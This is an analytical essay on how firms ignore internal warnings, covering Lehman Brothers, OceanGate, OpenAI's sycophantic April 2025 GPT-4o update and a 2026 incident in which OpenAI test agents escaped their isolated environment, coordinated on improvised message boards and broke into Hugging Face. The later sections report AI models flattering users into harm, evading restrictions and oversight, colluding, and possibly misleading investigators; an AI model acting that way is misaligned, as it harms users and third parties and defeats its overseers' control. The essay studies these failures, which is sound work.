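Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, set written limits on its risks and employed a large staff to monitor them, but the executives who wanted the bank to grow could raise the limits themselves. In September 2008 it filed for bankruptcy, in what CNNMoney (2010) called the largest Chapter 11 filing in financial history. OceanGate, a far smaller company based in Washington State, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its submersible *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. Employees of both firms had objected to the risks beforehand, some in writing.

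Boeing and LILCO survived their mistakes, partly because other people paid for much of the damage. In Carlsmith's model, a company may deploy a dangerous system because it gives too little weight to the harm to others. A risk to the company's own existence ought to be different, since its leaders have every reason to count it. Whether they do is a practical question for AI companies. Anthropic named human extinction as a business risk in its October 2026 share prospectus.

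### Why a firm might risk its own existence

The people in charge may keep the gains if a risky decision works out, while others bear most of the loss if it doesn't. They may also believe the risk is small. Or the firm may be in so much trouble that its leaders prefer a long shot to a safer choice, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

Gambling can make sense for a troubled firm because its owners cannot lose more than they have put in. If a company has assets worth *V* and debts of *D*, its shareholders' stake is worth

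$$\max(V-D,\,0)$$

Suppose a bank owes $100 billion and can make a bet with an equal chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $20 billion, for an average loss of $5 billion. If the bank's assets are worth $150 billion, the shareholders bear that whole expected loss and should refuse. If the assets are worth $110 billion, the shareholders' $10 billion stake becomes either $20 billion or nothing. The bet costs them nothing on average, because the lenders absorb $10 billion of the loss if it fails. If the assets are worth only $101 billion, the shareholders have $1 billion to lose and an even chance of ending up with $11 billion, so they should want to bet.

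The three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Leaders keep the gains while losses fall on others | They take money out early, or stay out of danger themselves |
| Leaders sincerely underestimate the risk | They leave their own money or lives at stake, and change course if a warning convinces them |
| A firm in trouble gambles | It takes bigger risks after its losses begin, and hides its condition |

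### How Lehman's limits gave way

Until 2006 Lehman mostly bought mortgages and other loans to sell them on. That year its leaders decided to keep more investments on the bank's own books, particularly commercial property, loans for company takeovers, and stakes in private companies. These can be very profitable but are hard to sell in a bad market. Valukas (2010) investigated the results for the bankruptcy court, with a team that reviewed about 34 million pages of documents. According to *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Lehman's hard-to-sell assets doubled by one measure, from $87 billion in late 2006 to $175 billion in early 2008.

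Lehman's main control was a "risk appetite" limit, based on how much it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. At the end of 2006 its executives raised the limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. To justify the higher figure, Lehman changed how it calculated the limit, which by itself added several hundred million dollars. By December 2007 it had raised the limit twice more, to $4.0 billion.

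Lehman also had limits on particular kinds of investment. It eventually exceeded its limit on commercial property by 70 percent and its limit on takeover loans by 100 percent, partly because the market had weakened and it could not sell those investments. It stopped enforcing a cap on the size of single loans because it had lost business to bigger rivals because of it. On 24 of its largest loan deals, Lehman committed about $10 billion more than the cap would have allowed. Antoncic wanted to keep the cap, and so did Alex Kirk, who ran the loan business. The chief executive, Richard Fuld, and two other senior executives overruled them.

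Lehman's stress tests were supposed to show how much it could lose in an event like the 1987 stock market crash. But the tests left out commercial property and private companies, and until late 2007 they also left out takeover loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made. Omitting the loans seems to have been an oversight. Leaving out property had been reasonable when Lehman owned little of it, but nobody changed the tests as the holdings grew. In 2008 staff tried a test that included the property and private companies and got a possible loss of $9.4 billion, $7.4 billion of it from those assets. Nobody showed this result to senior management. Valukas (2010) told Congress that the stress testing was meaningless at best, and at worst misleading because it gave false comfort.

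In May 2007 Lehman agreed to help buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments. The deal included a $2.3 billion ownership stake that Lehman hoped to sell within months. Its risk managers told Valukas they had little say in the decision. Lehman left the stake out of its risk figures until August, although including it would have shown immediately that the bank was over its risk limit. The board did not learn until October that Lehman had been over the limit for more than four months. An earlier warning might not have helped. The directors had supported the growth strategy knowing it meant more risk. They generally said they would have liked more information but would not necessarily have acted on it.

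### What happened to the objectors at Lehman

Michael Gelband, who ran the division that dealt in bonds, loans and mortgages, joined Kirk in opposing a number of the takeover loans because they earned too little for the risk. In April 2007 Kirk emailed him that the risk on the bank's loan commitments was triple its previous high. Lehman replaced Gelband in May, and one of the reasons Valukas gives is that he was not aggressive enough about growth. Press reports before the bankruptcy said that Lehman also removed Antoncic that year because of her opposition. These reports are weaker evidence than the account of Gelband's departure, which draws on interviews with the executives involved. But Antoncic plainly had no power to refuse the risks she argued against. Researchers have since studied whether banks with stronger risk officers did better.

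Fuld thought Gelband was fighting over internal accounting. Gelband's division carried the takeover loans on its books but got credit for only half of the income, which gave Fuld a weak reason to discount the warning. Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, soon reached much the same view of the loans. He thought he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld, and on 31 May he showed Fuld a calculation that the loans could lose $3.2 billion in a bad market. Fuld was surprised and concerned. Four weeks later, he and two colleagues authorized a plan to cut the bank's loan commitments from $36 billion to $20 billion by the end of the year.

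Fuld changed course when somebody he had just promoted gave him a number, which is some of the best evidence that he had not understood the danger. But Lehman made another $25.4 billion of commitments between that conversation and a slowdown in August, because many deals were already under negotiation and executives did not think they could drop them abruptly.

Lehman's leaders also had reasons for their confidence. They believed the crisis in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) would not spread to the rest of the economy, and many regulators made the same mistake. Lehman had expanded successfully in earlier downturns while its competitors pulled back. Its leaders chose the growth strategy in 2006, when business was good, so it did not begin as a desperate gamble.

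The gambling explanation fits 2008 somewhat better. Lehman increasingly used an accounting device called Repo 105 to move assets, up to $50 billion of them, off its books just before it reported its finances. By then its executives clearly knew that the balance sheet looked bad. But hiding a risk is different from taking a new one, and Lehman was also trying, too slowly, to sell property. Valukas found grounds for legal claims against Fuld and three other executives over the failure to disclose Repo 105, but none over the risk decisions. That is weak evidence about motives, because Delaware law, which applied to Lehman because it was incorporated there, protects executives from liability for bad business decisions unless those decisions were reckless or irrational.

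### Did the bankers have enough to lose?

Top executives at Lehman had already taken home large sums before the bank collapsed. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) made this point in reply to defenders of Wall Street, who argued that Fuld had supposedly lost $1 billion on his Lehman shares and would not knowingly have bet that much on a bank he expected to fail. The paper examined the five top executives at Lehman and the five at Bear Stearns, another investment bank that collapsed in 2008. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009), the ten received $491 million in cash bonuses from 2000 to 2008 and sold shares for $1,966 million, adjusted for inflation, an average of about $246 million each.

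These figures show that the executives could lose all their remaining shares and still be rich, but not that anyone expected to lose them. A cautious financial adviser would tell any executive to sell some shares, because it is unwise to have your job and your savings depend on the same company. To support the claim that executives knowingly left others with the losses, we would want evidence that they sold much faster as the warnings came in during 2007.

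Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied bank chief executives more generally. They found that the executives did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and found no evidence that they had hedged against a fall in the share price. As a result, the executives lost enormous sums. This is good evidence that most of them did not see the crisis coming. It is compatible with what Bebchuk and his colleagues found, because executives can take out a fortune and still lose heavily on the shares they keep.

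Fahlenbrach and Stulz also compared banks with each other and found that those whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better. There was some evidence that they did worse, whereas one might expect them to have done better if poor incentives had caused the disaster. The published version of the paper, *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011), also reports that banks which paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger share in cash bonuses, did not do worse. These results are awkward for the governments that regulated bankers' pay after the crisis, because the reforms were based on the assumption that pay had led to excessive risk-taking, as Bhagat and Bolton (2011) observed.

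But the results do not rule out incentives as a cause. Shareholders' interests differ from those of lenders and the public. In the example of the bank with $110 billion in assets, a chief executive who cared only about shareholders would have no reason to turn down a bet that loses $5 billion on average. Lehman had little shareholder money relative to its debts, so giving its executives more shares might not have made them any more careful.

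Sincere overconfidence seems to be the best single explanation for Lehman's decisions in 2006 and early 2007. But people who are already rich, and whose lenders will absorb part of any loss, have less reason to check whether their confidence is justified.

### The warnings at OceanGate

Rush piloted *Titan* himself, so he was exposed to the worst loss. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes the vessel's carbon-fibre hull, which was glued to titanium ends. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first version before the company's engineers handed it over to his team. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report on 26 components that needed repair or further attention, and advised against using the submersible in any trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. In the report (OceanGate, 2018), he also complained that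 the engineering director had refused to give him the viewport's pressure-test results.

The next day, Lochridge argued for more hull tests in a two-hour meeting with Rush. OceanGate fired him four days later, saying that he and Rush were at an "impasse" over the hull. He filed a complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation against whistleblowers, and OceanGate sued him for sharing confidential information with the agency. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December because of the strain on him and his wife.

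His warning concerned a hull that OceanGate later replaced, so he did not predict the exact failure of 2023. But the U.S. Coast Guard listed inadequate design and testing among the main causes of the implosion, which supports his central complaint.

An outside certifier could have settled the argument by checking *Titan* against established standards. In 2018 more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter urging Rush to follow normal industry practice. He phoned the person who had started the letter, but OceanGate never had the vessel certified.

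In December 2018 Rush took *Titan* down alone to 3,939 metres, deeper than the *Titanic*. The following April he took three other people to 3,760 metres. One of them, who owned a submarine, heard noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down and asked what would make him stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives, but gave no criteria for stopping. That spring the engineering director refused to approve a trip to the *Titanic*, and in May a pilot found a crack about four feet long inside the hull.

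OceanGate told customers that it had cancelled the summer's expedition because the operator of its support ship had withdrawn. It did not mention the crack, and said it could not consider refunds until it had more money. In July it fired the engineering director. He later testified that Rush had blamed pressure from the board and told him that one of them had to go. The director had his own reputation to protect, and Rush had died and could not dispute his account, but the photographs and letters support the main facts about the crack.

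### Why Rush kept diving

OceanGate built a second hull and began taking customers to the *Titanic* in 2021. Rush relied heavily on sensors that recorded strain in the hull and the sound of damage to it. Employees said that pilots were supposed to abandon a dive after a certain number of sounds, but investigators found no written rule and no dive abandoned for this reason. An engineer from the University of Washington told investigators that the system could help OceanGate decide whether the hull was fit for its next dive, but could not predict a collapse during a dive. The strain readings changed after an incident on dive 80, but OceanGate kept using the hull. The National Transportation Safety Board called OceanGate's analysis of the data flawed (NTSB, 2025).

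Rush's death aboard the submersible is strong evidence that he thought the danger was small. If each dive had a 1 percent chance of killing him, 20 dives would have given him an 18 percent chance of dying. He may have accepted more risk than most people would, as some mountaineers do, but it is hard to believe he expected the hull to fail. In Carlsmith's terms, going aboard made *C*, the harm Rush had to consider, about as large as it could be for one person, but it did not correct his estimate of *p*, the probability of that harm.

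The risk was still unfair to Rush's passengers. The U.S. Coast Guard found that he had persistently misrepresented *Titan* as indestructible, so the passengers could not weigh the danger as he could.

There is also evidence that OceanGate was gambling. It was short of money, and its customers had already waited through cancelled expeditions in 2018 and 2019. The Coast Guard concluded that financial shortfalls and customers' expectations had taken priority over the authority of the person in charge of each dive. But OceanGate fired Lochridge four months before it cancelled its first *Titanic* expedition, so those cancellations cannot explain why Rush rejected his advice.

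The crack is harder to interpret. Rush kept it secret, which suggests he knew other people would see it as a reason to stop. According to a former director, he wanted to grind it out, repair the hull and dive again within three weeks. But he eventually replaced the hull, whereas someone set on gambling might have taken the cracked one to the *Titanic*.

What Rush understood about the strain readings after dive 80 would be the best evidence of whether he was overconfident or gambling. If someone had told him the hull was failing, his decision to continue would look much more like a gamble. The investigators found that OceanGate had never analysed the readings properly, and by 2023 it no longer employed an engineering director who might have explained them.

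## OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025: testers' doubts against good numbers

OpenAI ran many tests on an April 2025 update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, whereas David Lochridge lost his job at OceanGate after asking for more tests. Most of OpenAI's results looked good, but some of its expert testers thought the new version behaved oddly. OpenAI launched it anyway and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a habit AI researchers call sycophancy.

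The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

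Some of the flattery was merely silly, as when ChatGPT told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. In a more worrying case described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them on speaking their truth. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

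### How the update came to flatter people

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

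A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen. If *m* is a response's score on the main signal and *u* its score from users, the total reward is

$$R = w\,m + (1-w)\,u$$

where *w* is the weight on the main signal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. At a weight of 0.8, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Nobody has to want a flatterer for this to happen. OpenAI said that each of its changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

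The way OpenAI chose among candidate versions probably made things worse, because picking the version that people like best favours flattery even if the training hasn't already done so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and picked a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users, and a version known internally as HH did best.

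### What the reviewers had in front of them

HH went through four main kinds of check before its launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
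| Trial with users (an A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right to experienced staff | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against OpenAI's own Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A sycophancy test was possible, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

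OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results solely because of its testers' subjective impressions. Positive signals from users led it to launch the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Why a measured benefit beat an unmeasured worry

Framing the question that way favoured launching. The testers had to justify a delay, as Thiokol's engineers did the night before the *Challenger* launch, and the testers had only an impression to support their case. A product manager can compare two return rates, but nobody knows how to weigh a sense that the model is "slightly off" against a gain in user satisfaction.

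OpenAI also misread the trial's results. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. A sycophantic model should therefore do at least as well as a sound one, so a good result was no evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI had also rewarded the model in training for pleasing users, so this part of its testing repeated the same bias.

Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, makes this more exact. If *S* means that the update is sycophantic, *N* that it is not, and *E* is a piece of evidence, then

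$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(N\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid N)}$$

Suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that expert testers complain about 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 updates, they would complain about 6 badly sycophantic ones and 9 others, so a complaint raises the probability of bad sycophancy from 10 percent to 40 percent. A good trial result should not lower that probability, because a badly sycophantic update is at least as likely as any other to produce one. A 40 percent chance of a serious fault would easily justify another week of checks.

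These figures are invented, and the real ones might be more favorable to OpenAI. If testers also complain about half of all sound updates, their complaints mean very little. They were judging partly by taste, and a company that waited until every tester was happy would seldom release anything. To judge how much weight their doubts deserved, we would need to know how often they had objected to earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI has not published this, and with only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, it can't have had many cases to learn from.

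In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, software developer Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest miss to be letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' vibe checks. This seems right about the April update, but trusting experts over metrics would be a poor general rule. The testers deserved more weight here because they were looking at something the metrics did not cover.

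### What staff had noticed

OpenAI's account and the later reporting differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off because it pushed too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

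Both accounts can be accurate if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. That would be a small case of structural secrecy, in which a precise worry became "slightly off" by the time it reached the decision-makers. OpenAI may also have played down the warning afterwards, or employees may have remembered it as clearer than it was. Somebody would have to publish the messages to settle this.

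User engagement influenced the decision more than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI mentioned "usage patterns" only as one of several things that a trial measures. Four employees said people in the trial were more likely to come back to HH every day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by then the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for his team. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This is a reasonable measure, but people also return to products that are bad for them.

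An earlier episode suggests that OpenAI required stronger evidence for a concern than for a benefit. Its safety researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use it more. The researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the idea made no progress for months. A break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so weak evidence should have been enough to try one.

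The public still doesn't know who approved the launch, a question Georgetown Law raised in July 2025. There is also no sign that a halt would have hurt OpenAI much, since it had a working version of GPT-4o in service and could have kept it for a few more weeks. Desperation is therefore a poor explanation. The people who decided had heard some version of the objection and weren't convinced, so this looks like a lost warning, though their interest in engagement may have made them easier to reassure.

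OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is harder to excuse. It went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. The chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. But GG was measurably better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it, and this time OpenAI knowingly accepted a milder form of the fault to keep those gains.

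### What the lawsuits add

Several lawsuits argue that the flattery was deliberate. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for a mother whose daughter died by suicide in July 2025 allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep people using it. They also allege that Altman overruled his safety team to rush out the original GPT-4o in 2024. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight more states were suing in October 2026. They accuse OpenAI of undermining safety for profit while letting people think it tested ChatGPT adequately.

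These are allegations, and they provide little evidence about the April decision in particular. Alice Carrier died more than two months after OpenAI withdrew HH. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are also suing, died on 11 April, two weeks before HH launched. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of his parents' case, alleges that OpenAI had twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. OpenAI (2025) responded that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats and left out needed context. After the states sued, OpenAI told reporters that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

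In the Carrier complaint's example of a sycophantic reply, ChatGPT took the user's side in a quarrel it had almost no information about. The reply dates from 21 April, before HH was released to the public. One reply is weak evidence, but it fits Altman's admission that the trouble started earlier.

The cases may matter more for the documents they uncover. In June 2026 the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI for information on, among other things, how the company keeps users engaged, according to Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

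### Can a tester's doubt now block a launch?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for stopping a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

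When OpenAI made this promise, it did not say how strong a tester's qualitative signal must be, or whether the testers, the product team or one of the company's governance bodies would make the final decision. If the same managers weigh the same impressions against the same return rates, the new rule might change very little.

It is hard to find evidence that the rule has stopped a launch. Writing six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no launch that was blocked because of testers' impressions, but a blocked launch would leave little public evidence. Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing how often testers object and what happens next.

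OpenAI was later willing to release a safer model that some users liked less, but it also kept pursuing growth. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

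The better-documented change is that OpenAI now measures more of what it worries about. In 2026 it reported that giving the model GPT-5.5 Instant extra safety context had improved its safe responses by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm, with no meaningful loss in users' preference. When safety and preference are both measured, staff don't have to defend a concern on feeling alone. Sycophancy can be measured too, but it has persisted, and not only at OpenAI. Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic that show sycophancy in 25 percent of conversations with Claude about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

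### How far the case reaches

OpenAI recovered quickly because HH's fault was obvious. Users posted its absurd replies within hours, and OpenAI still had the previous version, GG, which took a day to restore. GG also flattered people, though less blatantly, and had been in use for about a month before HH replaced it. A more harmful fault could be much less obvious and so take longer to correct.

Restoring the earlier version also did not help people who had already acted on the model's advice. Someone who had stopped taking medication, for example, could still be in danger after the update was withdrawn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. These cases are not limited to the April update, and some of these people might have fallen ill anyway. A model that sabotaged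 its developer's systems or helped somebody make a weapon could do lasting damage on a far larger scale before anyone withdrew it.

OpenAI might well have taken a warning about weapons more seriously. It already had extensive tests for the severe dangers it knew about, and it regarded this update as fairly subtle. The April launch is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat a specific, documented threat to many lives, but better evidence of how it would treat a danger that nobody has yet built a test for. The first person to notice such a danger may have little more to report than Model Behavior did.

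## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings that did not stop the work

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. This was a much clearer warning than the GPT-4o testers' sense that something was slightly off, but OpenAI continued the work. In July, agents in one of its tests escaped their isolated environment, worked together without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

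This case happened during internal testing. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and a company can have good reasons to test a model it would never sell. But OpenAI had to decide several times whether to continue after somebody had seen a problem, and a company faces much the same decision before a launch. The intrusion was also what Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment, because the agents gained real influence outside the test.

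Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The law may still treat this more lightly than a product fault. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union requires a company to report serious incidents only once it has put a model on the market.

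### Who knew what, and who could have stopped it

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They give the following sequence:

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who could have stopped the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used an improvised message board and reached the internet | An internal team that saw some of this | The team or the people running the training; OpenAI hasn't said who had the authority |
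| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call responders, who traced it to a test and to the message board | The on-call staff, who advised that stopping was not required, or whoever took their advice |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | Responders, who found that agents had taken control of it | The leaders of the response |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | The same responders and leaders, without the full history | Whoever approved the restart |
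| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nobody who knew of it |
| 19 July | A security alert exposed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Responders, who made the link to Hugging Face the next day | The responders, who began stopping the tests |

OpenAI has not named the team that saw the problem in May or said whom the team told. OpenAI was training the prototype during the delay, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. An early halt might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as a safer test.

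The on-call staff had a much clearer view on 27 June. Their decision to continue had some justification, because the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and signs of hacking may look like the test working as intended. But OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and the staff had found them using a message board that nobody had given them and moving through the network. OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the staff thought it was safe to continue.

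The restart on 7 July was probably OpenAI's best opportunity to halt the work. The tests were already off, and OpenAI could have kept them off until somebody understood what the agents had been doing. Responders removed the stolen access, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't change the agents' tendency to look for another way out. By the next day, agents had reached the internet by a different route and set up a new message board. NASA made a similar mistake in 1985, when engineers blamed a badly burned O-ring on a weak leak test, strengthened the test and kept flying.

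OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have suspected the company's own agents until 20 July, after the alert about its own systems.

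OpenAI's technical report says that early warning signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its post says they "should have". The post's wording is franker and fits the record better.

### The employees who asked for more monitoring

Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from 29 September. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols.

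The employees were right about the gap. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly on large training runs and on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Wider monitoring would take a lot of computing power, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

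Their warning was fairly general. Nothing public suggests that either of them expected agents to attack another company, and OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment and thought it was sound. The executives could therefore have believed that better monitoring was desirable but not urgent. Their answer is troubling because, as the Times describes it, they responded to a question about safety by talking about the schedule.

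*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some development work and needed to improve its safety work faster. Two employees told the Times that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing and got either no answer or very slow action.

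The Times saw the emails, so the employees almost certainly raised the problem. We know less about how typical the exchange was, because unhappy employees chose to talk and OpenAI receives many security complaints. Staff may also complain less if they expect to be punished for it. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety employees whom OpenAI later dismissed say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies.

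### What outside investigators could check

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated independently, and three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

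The investigation produced useful evidence about the agents but very little about the people. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the team's observation in May, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and the data.

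OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that some of its decisions about editing and redaction were affected by its effort not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

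The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Public knowledge of who knew what at OpenAI still comes mostly from the company's own account and from employees who spoke anonymously.

### Why people who see a problem may not act

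The work may have continued because each person at OpenAI thought somebody else would deal with the warnings. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this idea, known as diffusion of responsibility, in a classic experiment published as *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

Each participant, a New York University student, sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and ask for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening.

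| People who could help, as the student understood it | Students who went for help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one person would help, if all behaved alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Students who thought they were the only listener also reacted faster, in 52 seconds on average, compared with 166 seconds for those who thought four others could hear. Darley and Latané did not think the students who stayed put were indifferent. Many had trembling hands or sweating palms and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

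The last column is a calculation rather than something the psychologists observed. With five real listeners, each acting independently, the chance that at least one would help is

$$1-(1-0.31)^5 \approx 84\%$$

Each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, but this victim would have had about the same chance of getting prompt help. These percentages are rough because the smallest and largest groups each had only 13 students.

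Groups can be less likely to report a possible danger when their members see how others react. In another 1968 study, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. If the three had acted independently, somebody would have reported it about 98 percent of the time. The students apparently took each other's calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. A responder's advice that a test can continue could reassure colleagues in the same way.

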